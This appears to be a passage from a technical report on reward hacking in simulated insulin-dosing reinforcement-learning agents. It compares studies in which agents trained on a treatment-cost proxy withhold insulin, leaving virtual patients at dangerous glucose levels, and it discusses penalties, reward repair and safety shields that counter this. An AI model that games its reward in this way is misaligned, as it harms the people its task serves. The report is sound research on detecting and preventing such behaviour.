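These two policies are invented, and the agents in the experiment might have differed by more insulin or by fewer lows, so a break-even threshold is more general. If insulin costs 32 cents a unit, each extra unit has to prevent about 12 minutes below 70 mg/dL to pay for itself. The threshold falls to about 3 minutes at 7.2 cents and about 1 minute at 2.5 cents. Anyone who repeats the experiment can check the trained agents against all three thresholds without running the simulator again.

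Caps on what patients pay change the calculation more than list prices do. Since 2023, people on Medicare have paid no more than $35 a month for each insulin they use, and the large manufacturers offer a similar limit to many other patients. An adult on 47 units a day uses about 1,430 units a month, which would cost $103 at NovoLog's list price. That patient is past the cap, so another unit costs them nothing, and any policy that reduces lows also reduces their expected bill. Someone else, usually an insurer, pays the rest. An experimenter who scores on cost should therefore say whose cost it is, because an agent can be aligned with the patient but misaligned with the insurer.

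### Is the healthier policy misaligned?

Doctors who consider glucose control the real goal would see better care at a higher cost here. This is misalignment only if the patient cares more about cost than health.

Pan and colleagues' text uses cost as the true reward, but their summary table lists the glucose environment's objective as minimizing health risk. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) train on cost and score on health instead.

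The defense of the original choice is that some patients ration insulin because they can't afford it. *Cost-Related Insulin Underuse Among Patients With Diabetes* (Herkert et al., 2019) reports a survey of 199 patients at a diabetes center in Connecticut, about one in four of whom had used less insulin than prescribed in the past year because of its cost. Gaffney et al. (2022) found in a 2021 national survey that about one in six American insulin users had rationed insulin. Both surveys predate the largest price cuts, so the share may be lower now. Older human insulins also cost much less than the newer products, though they act more slowly and are harder to time around meals.

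So price does belong in an account of what patients want, but this evidence fits the cost formula badly. The patients in Herkert's survey who had skimped on insulin were more likely to have poor glucose control, which is why doctors worry about rationing. With the cost formula as the true reward, a patient who rations insulin by halving every dose and spends the day at 300 mg/dL gets a better score than one who takes the full dose.

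A patient on a tight budget presumably wants the best glucose control the money can buy. That goal is easy to write down:

$$\text{minimize average risk, subject to } p\sum_t u_t \le B$$

where $p$ is the price of a unit and $B$ is what the patient can spend over the period. By this standard, using more insulin is no fault in itself. An agent fails the patient if it goes over the budget, or if it spends the budget wastefully when another policy could have achieved lower risk with the same insulin. The published result doesn't tell us whether the larger networks did either of these things, because it compares total cost and not the risk achieved at a given level of spending.

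Language-model tests by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues provide some indirect evidence of what people would assume the task is if nobody told them. Given only the task and the available measurements, the model wrote a reward that showed no clear agreement with the cost reward (the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient was only about one standard error from zero). When the model also received a realistic description of the cost-conscious goals, the coefficient was 0.79, so it could write a cost-conscious reward but had to be told that cost mattered.

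### What happens when a reward leaves out cost

The experiment still illustrates a point that holds whether or not cost should come first. If a reward ignores a resource, the agent has no reason to save it and gains by using more whenever that improves the proxy at all. For example, lowering a patient's steady glucose from 145 to 139 mg/dL improves Magni risk by less than 0.1 points per reading. An agent trained on Magni risk alone should make that improvement whether it takes one extra unit of insulin a day or ten. A small network may miss improvements that a larger one can find, so the waste grows with capability.

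Checking the correlation between the two rewards would not have revealed the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues measured it step by step in the glucose environment under an ordinary dosing policy and found it was positive. They had swapped the proxy and the true reward, but this doesn't matter because correlation is the same in both directions.

Timing is again the likely reason that the steps with the worst risk are also the most expensive, even though the cost consists mostly of insulin and insulin lowers risk. An ordinary policy gives its largest doses after meals, when glucose is high. Low readings also score badly on both measures. Across whole policies, however, the one that spends more on insulin may well have the lower average risk. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* confirms this conflict, reporting that the cost reward penalizes the policies that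 are best for the patient's health.

The glucose experiment is weaker as a demonstration because its two rewards differ in more than the price of insulin. Pan and colleagues' pandemic environment offers a clearer comparison. In the version that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues print, both rewards penalize critical cases, strict lockdowns and abrupt policy changes with identical weights, and the only difference is that one adds a political penalty for tightening restrictions while infections are low. If an agent trained without the political penalty does worse on the full reward, the missing term must be the cause.

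With glucose, going from risk to cost adds a price for insulin but also removes every penalty for high glucose. A larger network could lose true reward through sheer waste, or because it treated highs that the cost formula ignores, and the score can't separate the two. Keeping the health term in both rewards would fix this:

$$r_{proxy} = -\rho_t \qquad r_{true} = -\rho_t - \lambda u_t$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the risk at step $t$ and $\lambda$ is the number of risk points that one unit of insulin is worth. The true reward now falls only if $\lambda$ times the added insulin exceeds the reduction in risk. The objection that the agent was simply keeping the patient healthier no longer applies, because the true reward already includes that benefit.

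This design would also make the paper's classification easier to defend. Pan and colleagues classed the glucose mismatch as ontological, but if the proxy already contained the insulin term that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues print, part of the problem was misweighting. Fixing an ontological mismatch can require measuring something new, while fixing a wrong weight only requires a better number. The pump already records every insulin dose, so someone only has to choose $\lambda$.

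## Training on treatment cost and scoring on glucose risk

In the 2022 experiment, Pan and colleagues trained the agent on glucose risk and scored it on treatment cost. Researchers who later used the same environment swapped the two rewards, training the agent on cost and scoring it on the patient's health. In the best-documented of these later experiments, by Laidlaw and colleagues, the agent learned to save money by withholding insulin, and the patient's glucose rose far above the healthy range.

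The swap makes the result a clear case of misalignment, since nobody would defend this treatment. It also makes the proxy less believable, because few designers would train a real dosing system on a cost formula that ignores high glucose.

### Telling the two versions apart

Citations don't show which version a paper uses, because the later papers all credit the environment to Pan and colleagues. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* even says it uses the same glucose configuration as they did. The reader has to find the sentence that names the training reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) has the clearest labels. Its proxy is "expected patient cost" and its true reward is "magni_bg", the Magni risk of the patient's blood glucose.

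If a paper doesn't name the reward clearly, the size of the scores helps readers identify it. Over a 20-day run, the average virtual adult uses about $300 of insulin at the 2022 price, while Magni risk adds up to tens of thousands of points. The word "cost" can mislead because it has a different meaning in research on safe reinforcement learning. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the cost is a safety penalty based on predicted glucose and overly frequent interventions.

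| | Pan and colleagues | Laidlaw and colleagues | *Repairing Reward Functions* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | Glucose risk | Treatment cost | Treatment cost |
| True reward | Treatment cost | Glucose risk | Glucose risk |
| Point of comparison | Smaller networks | Imitation of a PID controller | Imitation of a few PID runs |
| Learning algorithm | Soft actor-critic | Proximal policy optimization | Proximal policy optimization |

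Scores from the two versions can't be compared, because a policy that fails in one may do very well in the other. An agent that gives almost no insulin scores very badly on glucose risk but would get a nearly perfect score under the 2022 rules. The larger networks in the 2022 experiment would count as an improvement under the later papers' rules.

Pan and colleagues varied the size of the network to see whether more capable agents do more damage. Laidlaw and colleagues kept the network at three layers of 64 units and varied the method of restraining it, so their results don't show whether the damage grows with capability.

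### Correlated proxies and the base policy

A reward can be a reasonable proxy only if it has something to do with the goal. Otherwise, an experimenter could train an agent on the exact opposite of the true reward and call the result reward hacking. Laidlaw and colleagues rule this out by requiring the two rewards to correlate under a base policy. They let the base policy run, record the proxy reward $\tilde R$ and the true reward $R$ at every step, and compute

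$$r = \mathbb{E}_{base}\left[\frac{\tilde R - \tilde m}{\tilde\sigma}\cdot\frac{R - m}{\sigma}\right]$$

Here $\tilde m$ and $m$ are the two rewards' averages under the base policy, and $\tilde\sigma$ and $\sigma$ are their standard deviations. If $r$ is above zero, $\tilde R$ is a correlated proxy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

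This definition does not require the two rewards to correlate in situations that the base policy never produces. If glucose stays between 60 and 350 mg/dL under the base policy, the rewards could correlate well in that range and disagree completely at 600 mg/dL. The definition also depends on the quality of the base policy. An agent that does slightly better than a poor base policy is not reward hacking by this definition, even if it treats the patient much worse than an agent trained on the true reward would.

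For glucose, the base policy is a neural network that Laidlaw and colleagues trained to reproduce a PID controller's doses, using data they generated with the controller. Every glucose agent started from this network. The agents trained on cost therefore began with an acceptable way of dosing and abandoned it during training.

### What happened without any restraint

The next table gives Laidlaw and colleagues' main results. Each trained agent's score is the median of five training runs, and scores closer to zero are better. The last column divides the total by the number of readings in a run.

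| Policy | True reward (thousands) | Risk per reading (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on glucose risk | −43.4 | 7.5 |
| Base policy | −72.6 | 12.6 |
| Trained on cost, no restraint | −599.0 | 104 |

This report infers the risk per reading from details in three papers. *Repairing Reward Functions* gives the length of a glucose run as 5,760 steps, which is 20 days of five-minute readings, and Liu and colleagues identify the true reward as Magni risk. The scores must be undiscounted sums over the run, because with a discount factor of 0.99, even the worst glucose level the simulator permits would total only about 36,000 points, half the base policy's total.

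A steady glucose of about 640 mg/dL has a Magni risk of 104, or about 590 mg/dL if the code uses the larger of the two published multipliers. A steady glucose of about 33 mg/dL would give the same risk, but the cost formula charges for low readings, and an agent that uses less insulin raises glucose. A real person at 600 mg/dL would need emergency treatment. The virtual patient can stay there for 20 days because the simulator doesn't model ketoacidosis.

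The five unrestrained agents scored almost the same, with a mean of −599,000 and a standard deviation of only 1,600 points, most likely because they all gave practically no insulin. The smallest penalties that Laidlaw and colleagues tried had little effect, and several of the agents trained with them also scored near −600,000.

The contrast is less informative than it looks, for two reasons. The researchers tuned the training settings partly to ensure that reward hacking would occur without restraint, so the result shows that it can happen but not how often it would. The base policy also seems fairly weak. Its average risk of 12.6 is well above the median of 8.86 that Fox and colleagues reported for their tuned PID controller, although the patients and the multiplier may differ.

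### Why small changes in dose go so far

One way to restrain the agent is to penalize it for dosing differently from the base policy. At each step, the method compares how likely each policy is to give each possible dose and reduces the agent's reward according to the difference. Developers of language models commonly use a similar penalty when they train on human preferences.

With this kind of penalty, the glucose agent did not beat the base policy's score of −72,600. Its best score was −73,400, or −74,800 with a second way of measuring the difference. The penalty did prevent the disastrous score of −599,000.

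Laidlaw and colleagues explain the failure by plotting doses and glucose levels under the policy trained on cost and the base policy. The policy trained on cost tends to give slightly less insulin, and at any single step the two are hard to tell apart. Over a whole run, the small shortfalls add up, and typical glucose levels end up far outside the healthy range.

For example, an adult on 47 units of insulin a day receives an average of about 0.163 units per five-minute step. If the agent cuts every dose by 10%, the patient gets about 0.016 units less per step, worth half a cent at the 2022 price. Over a day, the patient misses 4.7 units, which corresponds to a glucose rise of 188 mg/dL if one unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL. The real rise would be smaller, partly because the kidneys excrete glucose when its level is high, but the shortfall continues the next day.

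A penalty on doses also does not account for how the patient reached the current glucose level. At 500 mg/dL, the method compares the agent's dose with the one the base policy would give at that level. If the doses are similar, the penalty is almost zero, even though glucose might never reach 500 mg/dL under the base policy.

Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that, for any correlation below 1 and almost any penalty based on differences in actions, there is an environment in which a policy improves the penalized objective but loses true reward. The proof rules out a general guarantee for such penalties, but it doesn't show that they always fail.

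### Penalizing changes in where the patient ends up

The alternative is to compare the situations that the two policies produce. A policy's occupancy measure describes how often each combination of state $s$ and action $a$ occurs when the policy runs, with later steps counting for less:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\big(p_0 + \gamma p_1 + \gamma^2 p_2 + \dots\big)$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the patient is in state $s$ and the policy takes action $a$ at step $t$. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the frequencies add up to 1. In the glucose task, the state is the recent history of readings and doses, and the action is the next dose. A policy that keeps the patient near 500 mg/dL has a very different occupancy measure from one that keeps the patient near 150 mg/dL, even if their doses are similar.

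Laidlaw and colleagues measure the difference with the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{base}(s,a)} - 1\right]$$

The divergence grows quickly when the new policy often visits situations that were rare under the base policy. A simplified example classes each glucose reading only as above or below 400 mg/dL. If 1% of readings are above 400 under the base policy, the divergence is 0.82 when the new policy raises this share to 10%, and about 24 when it raises it to 50%.

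The agent then maximizes the proxy reward minus a penalty:

$$J(\pi,\tilde R) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2} \qquad\text{with}\qquad \lambda = \tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$$

$J(\pi,\tilde R)$ is the policy's average proxy reward, weighted by its occupancy measure. The penalty is weaker when the proxy correlates more strongly with the true reward.

The formula for $\lambda$ comes from a guarantee. After scaling both rewards to have a standard deviation of 1 under the base policy, one can split the proxy into $r$ times the true reward plus a remainder. The remainder has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, and a new policy can raise its average by at most that amount times $\sqrt{\chi^2}$. Any larger gain in the proxy must come partly from the true reward:

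$$\frac{\text{gain in } R}{\sigma} \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\text{gain in } \tilde R}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

Suppose the correlation is 0.9, the divergence is 1 and the agent improves the proxy by 0.6 standard deviations. The penalty term is 0.44, so the true reward must rise by at least 0.18 standard deviations. If the correlation is 0.5 instead, the penalty term is 0.87 and the same proxy improvement doesn't guarantee any rise in the true reward.

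The guarantee requires that the new policy avoid situations that never occur under the base policy. It also requires knowing $r$, which depends on the true reward that the designer supposedly can't write down. A designer could perhaps estimate $r$ by asking doctors to rate a sample of the base policy's records, but their ratings would also contain errors.

Nobody can count how often each four-hour history occurs, so Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the frequencies with a second neural network, called a discriminator. It learns to tell the new policy's steps from the base policy's, and its output gives an estimate of the ratio $\mu_\pi/\mu_{base}$. The agent then trains on an adjusted reward:

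$$R'(s,a) = \tilde R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\cdot\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{base}(s,a)}$$

With this method, the agent trained on cost scored −47,600 on glucose risk, the true reward. The base policy scored −72,600 and an agent trained on glucose risk scored −43,400, so the agent trained on cost achieved about 86% of the improvement that came from training on the true reward.

Training on cost can improve the patient's health, probably because the penalty keeps the agent close to situations that already occur under the base policy. The two rewards correlate in those situations, so the cheap ones tend to be healthy. When the agent makes them more common, it also makes good glucose levels more common.

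An occupancy measure that covers states but not the current dose gave a best score of −54,700, still much better than the base policy. However, the guarantee covers this version only when rewards don't depend on the action, and the cost of insulin depends on the dose.

### How narrow the good settings are

The strength of the penalty, $\lambda$, has a large effect on the result. The next table gives the median true reward, in thousands, for each strength of the chi-squared penalty. The base policy scores −72.6.

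| $\lambda$ | Penalty on doses | Penalty on states | Penalty on states and doses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | −580.7 | −484.2 | −164.0 |
| 0.001 | −94.2 | −263.9 | −127.0 |
| 0.0025 | −97.1 | −146.4 | −93.3 |
| 0.005 | −76.6 | −109.7 | −55.2 |
| 0.01 | −84.7 | −72.8 | −47.5 |
| 0.025 | −85.6 | −54.3 | −50.9 |
| 0.05 | −74.8 | −57.1 | −113.3 |

(The best scores for the two occupancy penalties differ slightly from those in the paper's main results, which give −54.7 and −47.6.)

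With the penalty on states and doses, three of the seven settings, ranging from 0.005 to 0.025, beat the base policy. Halving the smallest of these or doubling the largest gives an agent that treats the patient worse than the base policy does. Laidlaw and colleagues also tested 14 strengths of a penalty based on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between two distributions. Three of these beat the base policy when applied to states and doses, and the best scored −48,900. Across both measures, none of the 21 penalties on doses alone beat the base policy.

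The bad result at 0.05 is surprising because a very strong penalty should bring the agent back to the base policy's −72,600. Part of the loss must come from the training procedure. One possible cause is the division by $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ in the adjusted reward. This quantity is close to zero when the two policies are nearly identical, so small errors in the discriminator could produce large errors in the reward. The five runs at this setting also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32,800, compared with 600 at the best setting.

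A designer could try to calculate $\lambda$ from the formula by guessing the correlation. In the glucose environment, $\tilde\sigma$ is 0.05, so the three good settings correspond to correlations between about 0.87 and 0.995. A guess of 0.9 would give a $\lambda$ of 0.022, which is inside the good range, but a guess of 0.5 would give 0.043, close to the setting that failed.

Laidlaw and colleagues tried every setting, scored the finished agents on the true reward and published the best scores. As Liu and colleagues point out, a designer who doesn't know the true reward couldn't choose a setting this way.

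The best setting also changes with the details of the experiment, so a designer can't safely copy one from another glucose experiment. *Repairing Reward Functions* repeated the search with a weaker base policy and shorter training, and got the best results from a KL penalty of 0.06 on states and doses. In the original experiment, the best value was 0.015, and the 0.06 penalty scored −78,300, worse than the base policy.

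### Planning for the worst correlated reward

Liu and colleagues try to avoid relying on one proxy. They consider every possible reward that has a given correlation with the proxy under the base policy, and train the agent to do as well as possible on the worst of them. With both rewards scaled to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a policy's worst-case score is

$$r\,x - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - x^2}$$

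where $x$ is the policy's average proxy reward. In the earlier example, with a correlation of 0.9, a divergence of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.6, the worst case is a true gain of 0.19. The earlier guarantee gave 0.18, so the new one is slightly tighter. The two methods are close relatives, since both reward a gain in the proxy and penalize a change in occupancy.

For glucose, Liu and colleagues trained agents with several correlation values and chose 0.9 because it gave the best worst-case score. This selection doesn't use the true reward, so it is more realistic than choosing the best finished agent by its glucose risk. Their agents had better worst-case scores than agents trained with the earlier method and were competitive with them on the true reward.

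The worst-case score is hard to interpret medically because it comes from whichever reward function makes the agent score worst, and that function need not reflect anything a patient or doctor cares about. The researchers have a second method that limits the possible rewards to weighted sums of known measurements, but they didn't use it for glucose. Both glucose rewards consist of a single measurement, and choosing a sensible set of health measurements would have required knowing what doctors want.

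Liu and colleagues also found that the discriminator in the original method received too little training to estimate the occupancy ratios well, so they trained theirs for longer. In the glucose environment, their discriminator detected no situations that were new compared with the base policy. There may have been none, but they warn that the network could have missed rare ones. Laidlaw and colleagues had compared their discriminator's output with exact ratios for one glucose agent and found a good match.

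### Repairing the cost reward with preferences

Such penalties limit how far the agent can optimize the misspecified reward but don't change the reward itself. *Repairing Reward Functions* instead corrects the reward, using Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR).

The method first trains an agent on the cost reward. A judge then compares pairs of runs, one from the agent and one from a reference policy, and picks the better run in each pair. The reference policy here is a network that imitates a handful of runs by a PID controller. Another network learns a correction $g$ so that the repaired reward $\tilde R + g$ ranks the runs in each pair as the judge did. A new agent trains on the repaired reward, and the process repeats.

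Many different corrections would fit the same judgments. If the judge prefers run A but the proxy favors run B, the correction could raise A's reward or lower B's. PBRR favors lowering B's by training the correction to minimize

$$L_{pref} + \lambda_1\,\text{avg}\big[g(A)^2 + g(B)^2\big] + \lambda_2\,\text{avg}\big[g(\text{better run})^2\big]$$

$L_{pref}$ is large when the repaired reward ranks pairs differently from the judge. The second term discourages changes to the reward on pairs that the original proxy ranked correctly. On pairs that the proxy ranked wrongly, the third term discourages changes to the better run's reward, so most of the correction falls on the worse run. Both weights shrink as the number of correctly ranked pairs grows.

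In each round of the glucose experiment, the judge compares each of the agent's 39 records with each of the reference policy's 39, making 1,521 comparisons. To save memory, the researchers cut each 20-day run into three segments of 1,920 steps, or six and two-thirds days.

The judge is a formula, not a doctor. It adds up the true reward of each segment and prefers A to B with probability

$$P(A \text{ preferred}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(A)-R(B))}}$$

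This judge can detect much smaller differences than a person could. With a discount factor of 0.99, a difference of 0.05 points of Magni risk at every step adds up to 5 points, and the judge then chooses correctly 99.3% of the time. The researchers tested noisier judgments only in a different environment.

The discount also gives most of each segment little weight in the judge's comparisons. If discounting restarts with each segment, the first day carries almost 95% of the weight. A policy that doses well for a day and then lets glucose drift upward could win most of its comparisons.

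After a virtual patient dies, every later reward in the run is zero. Unless the true reward includes a large penalty for death, like the one Fox and colleagues added, a patient who dies early could score better than one who lives on with high glucose.

Within these limits, PBRR worked well. The paper scales scores so that the reference policy gets 0 and an agent trained on the true reward gets 1. After two rounds, or 3,042 comparisons, PBRR scored substantially higher on glucose than every alternative, and its final agent outscored the reference policy. The alternatives included learning a reward from preferences alone, learning a correction without the reference policy, and keeping the cost reward with an occupancy penalty. When the researchers repeated the main comparison with nine training runs per method, PBRR was significantly better than each alternative in at least one round.

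The comparison with occupancy penalties doesn't overturn the earlier result. Those penalties keep the agent near the base policy, so they work less well when that policy is poor, and *Repairing Reward Functions* deliberately used a weaker one. PBRR also received thousands of judgments based on the true reward, while an agent with only a penalty received none during training.

Cost was a hard case for PBRR because its design works best when the proxy is too optimistic, meaning that it never gives a lower reward than the true one. The cost reward breaks this assumption because it penalizes healthy treatment for using insulin. (Taken literally, the assumption compares dollars with risk points, so changing the scale of either reward could make it true or false.)

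PBRR still did better than the alternatives. Removing the third term, which expresses the assumption most directly, hurt the glucose results more than removing the second. A plausible reason is that the cost reward's worst error is an overestimate. It treats a day at 600 mg/dL as free, so the correction has to lower the reward for such days.

When the researchers also replaced half of the comparisons with pairs in which both runs came from the current agent, performance on glucose fell in later rounds. If both runs keep the patient at dangerously high glucose, the judge's choice gives little information about good treatment.

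When the researchers trained new agents from scratch on the repaired reward for the usual number of steps, the agents scored close to those trained on the true reward. With much longer training, the glucose agents got worse, evidently because the repaired reward still contained errors that they learned to exploit. The researchers suggest training new agents for only as long as the agents used during the repair were trained.

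Each agent in the repair process trained for 1.5 million steps, or about 14 simulated years, while Laidlaw and colleagues trained theirs for 50 million steps, or about 475 years. A developer who repaired a reward using short training runs and then used it for a longer final run could bring back the original problem, and would need an independent measure of the patient's health to notice.

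## Testing a controller on patients it was not trained on

An agent can treat a patient badly because its reward was wrong, or because the patient responds differently from those it trained on. Both failures can produce the same average score. Telling them apart requires testing the agent on patients it has never treated and comparing it with a second agent trained on the true reward.

### How virtual patients differ

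The 30 patients in simglucose share one set of equations but have different parameters. They differ in how quickly they absorb food and insulin, how strongly insulin acts, and how much glucose the liver releases. The most obvious difference is weight, which ranges from 23.7 to 45.5 kg for the ten children and from 63.0 to 111.1 kg for the ten adults, according to *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*.

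Weight matters because glucose spreads through about 1.85 deciliters per kilogram in all age groups. If 10 grams of glucose entered the blood at once, blood glucose would rise by about 150 mg/dL in a child of average weight and about 63 mg/dL in an average adult.

Insulin needs vary just as widely. Fox and colleagues list each patient's daily insulin. They divide 1,800 by that amount to get the fall in glucose per unit of insulin, as Doyle and colleagues did. They divide 500 by the same amount to get the grams of carbohydrate that one unit covers.

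| Patient | Insulin per day (units) | Fall per unit (mg/dL) | Dose for 60 g of carbohydrate (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| child#003 | 16.0 | 112 | 1.9 |
| child#001 | 17.5 | 103 | 2.1 |
| child#005 | 40.9 | 44 | 4.9 |
| adult#004 | 33.8 | 53 | 4.1 |
| adult#001 | 50.4 | 36 | 6.0 |
| adult#005 | 68.3 | 26 | 8.2 |

By these rules, one unit of insulin given at 150 mg/dL lowers adult#001 to about 114 and child#001 to about 47, which is low enough to need immediate treatment.

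Children are usually the hardest group because a small dosing error has a large effect on their glucose. An extra half unit of insulin lowers glucose by about 52 mg/dL in child#001 and 18 mg/dL in adult#001. But age is only a rough guide, since child#005 needs more insulin than adult#004. Fox and colleagues found that the four patients most prone to catastrophic failure were two children, an adolescent and an adult.

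Some studies leave children out. Lv and colleagues tested only the ten adults, and Hettiarachchi, Malagutti and colleagues (2024) tested *G2P2C*, a learning algorithm that also forecasts glucose, on adults and adolescents. We can learn little from these results about children, for whom mistakes are most dangerous.

### Scaling doses to the patient

A policy network typically outputs a number in a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, which the software converts to a dose. In RL4BG, the conversion depends on the patient.

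Fox and colleagues set the maximum insulin rate at 43.2 times the patient's basal rate, so one five-minute step can deliver 3.6 hours' worth of basal insulin, roughly a mealtime dose. If basal insulin is 48% of the daily total, as Hettiarachchi and colleagues assume, the maximum dose per step is about 1.3 units for child#001 and 3.6 for adult#001. Any negative output means no insulin, which makes it easy for the network to give none between meals.

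Both choices helped. Removing the negative half of the range for child#001 raised the rate of catastrophic failure from 0 to 6.6% of test runs. Removing the scaling for the four failure-prone patients raised median Magni risk from 9.92 to 11.23.

Other experiments use the same insulin range for every patient. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) allows up to 0.5 units a minute, and a single decision can last two hours, so one decision can deliver up to 60 units, more than three days' insulin for child#001. A trained agent should rarely come near that limit, but the range would not protect a child if it did.

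### Whom to train on

One option is to train a separate policy for each patient. Fox and colleagues did this in their main experiment. Hettiarachchi and colleagues did too, using 800,000 steps per patient, or about 7.6 simulated years. The policy can fit the patient closely, but testing it on the same patient tests only how it handles new meals and new sensor noise.

A policy trained for a whole age group, or for all patients, has to infer the current patient's insulin sensitivity from recent glucose readings and doses, but it can treat a new patient immediately. A compromise is to start from a general policy and fine-tune it on each patient.

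Fox and colleagues tried a simple version of fine-tuning, in which they took a network trained on one child, adolescent or adult and continued training it on another patient from the same age group. With no data from the new patient, median risk was 10.31, worse than the 8.86 of their tuned PID controller. It fell to 7.95 after 200 days of data and to 6.83 after the full 1,000 days, close to the 6.50 of agents trained from scratch on 6,000 days.

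No test run ended in catastrophic failure before fine-tuning, but the failure rate rose to 0.5% after 100 days of fine-tuning and then fell to 0.22%. The researchers suggest that the agents may have learned to treat patients too aggressively. A fine-tuned policy therefore needs to be tested again for rare failures, even if the starting policy had none.

A thousand days is still far too long for a real patient. Lv and colleagues trained on several virtual adults and then fine-tuned on about six days of data from a new one. They also reused old training data, giving more weight to data that resembled the new patient's. With ordinary, unannounced meals, the fine-tuned agent kept glucose in range 80.0% of the time and caused no lows.

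The fine-tuned agent had worked well on a new patient, but it did not when the meals were also larger than any in training. With these meals, again unannounced, patients spent an average of 10.3% of the time below 70 mg/dL under the fine-tuned agent, compared with 0.5% under agents that had trained extensively on each patient. Combining the fine-tuned agent with MPC reduced this to 0.1%.

### Safe agents on unseen patients

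Safe reinforcement learning trains an agent to maximize reward while keeping its expected cost, a separate measure of danger, below a limit. The agent can learn to respect that limit only in the patients it trains on. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* tested such agents on other patients.

The researchers trained eight algorithms on patient #01 of each age group, with separate policies for type 1 diabetes and two forms of type 2. Each policy trained for five million steps, about 47 simulated years, in one-day episodes. They then tested it for seven days on patients #02 to #10 without further training, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

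For seven of the algorithms, average time in range fell from 83–89% on the training patients to 74–78% on the new ones, and average Kovatchev risk rose from 3.3–4.8 to 5.7–6.6. The eighth algorithm, PCPO, had a time in range of only 37% on its training patients and 39% on the new ones. It had failed to learn the task at all, which its score on new patients alone would not have shown.

Some of the drop of about ten points may have occurred because patients #02 to #10 are harder to treat, not because the agents generalized poorly. The study didn't train agents on those patients, which would have helped test this. Fox and colleagues considered child#001 and adult#001 difficult, which counts against this explanation. But the 2026 study altered the simglucose patients, for example by doubling the rate at which they absorb food, so their difficulty may have changed.

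The researchers then added a predictive shield, a program that checks the agent's proposals during testing. It takes the agent's most likely boluses, pairs each with every possible meal size, and forecasts glucose for the next two hours. If a forecast falls below 80 mg/dL or rises too high, the shield makes that action less likely. In the main tests, even the smallest penalty cuts an action's odds relative to an unpenalized action by a factor of about 150. Below 60 mg/dL, the shield instead makes a rescue snack much more likely and any bolus less likely.

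They compared it with a rule-based shield that reacts to current glucose, its trend and active insulin. The table shows results for two of the algorithms, constrained policy optimization (CPO) and PPO-Lag, in type 1 diabetes.

| Algorithm and shield | Time in range (%) | Kovatchev risk | Low events (%) | High events (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO, none | 81.7 | 4.8 | 12.4 | 0.3 |
| CPO, rule-based | 82.7 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 7.1 |
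| CPO, predictive | 86.9 | 3.2 | 5.5 | 0.2 |
| PPO-Lag, none | 78.7 | 5.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| PPO-Lag, rule-based | 73.2 | 9.4 | 3.5 | 14.2 |
| PPO-Lag, predictive | 85.8 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 2.4 |

The predictive shield has the best time in range and the lowest Kovatchev risk for both algorithms. The rule-based shield prevents more lows but leads to many more highs. The researchers call this a failure, but Magni risk penalizes lows more heavily and might rank the two shields differently.

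The paper reports an average gain of 6.08 points of time in range for type 1 diabetes, but the average across all eight algorithms in its table is 4.5. The higher figure matches the table only if one leaves out PCPO and CUP, both of which did slightly worse with the shield.

The shield also has a guarantee that depends on accurate forecasts. If the forecast is at most 10 mg/dL too high with some probability, glucose stays above 70 mg/dL after a permitted action with at least that probability. The researchers set the 10 mg/dL margin at about twice their overall forecast error of 4.4 mg/dL, but the average error was 30.0 mg/dL for children with type 1 diabetes, 16.3 for adolescents and 12.8 for adults. All three averages exceed the margin, so the guarantee gives these patients little protection, and it gives children the least.

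A shield can also hide a bad reward by blocking some of the doses that the reward encourages. It would probably help less with an agent that has learned to withhold insulin, because it checks only the boluses that the agent already favors. Researchers studying misspecified rewards should therefore also report results without the shield.

### Training on resampled records

Frost and colleagues studied agents that learn from stored records instead of by trial and error. Entries in medical records are irregularly timed, and researchers often average them into blocks of several hours before training. This can reverse the apparent order of cause and effect. Suppose glucose spikes at 13:10 and a nurse raises the insulin at 13:25. Both fall in the two-hour block from 12:00 to 14:00. The usual method pairs each insulin decision with the glucose from the previous block, so the spike seems to follow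 the increase in insulin. In records from 12,238 intensive-care patients, this happened to over 70% of the glucose readings that had prompted a change in insulin.

To measure the effect on treatment, the researchers split the 30 virtual patients into 18 for training, 6 for validation and 6 for testing, with equal numbers from each age group. They trained an agent to make decisions at random intervals of 10 minutes to two hours, and stopped at a version that was competent but imperfect. This agent stood in for a clinician and generated 10 million steps of records. The researchers then trained three algorithms on each of four versions of the records: the original, one that treated every ten-minute step as a new decision, one averaged over two hours and one averaged over four. They trained each combination 50 times and ran 30 two-day episodes per test patient.

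Two of the algorithms outperformed the stand-in clinician when trained on the original records. When trained on records averaged into four-hour blocks, every algorithm did worse than the clinician, and up to 60% worse than with the original records. A standard method for estimating performance from the averaged records predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the algorithms achieved.

The test patients and the underlying reward were the same in each comparison, so neither can explain the loss. Someone who saw only the low score on six new patients could easily have blamed either one. (The paper calls its reward Magni risk, but the constants are Kovatchev's.)

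The 50 training runs give a good estimate of how much luck in training affects the results, but they don't make up for having only six test patients, two from each age group. The headline scores also leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs. This makes the average more stable, but the worst quarter is particularly relevant to safety.

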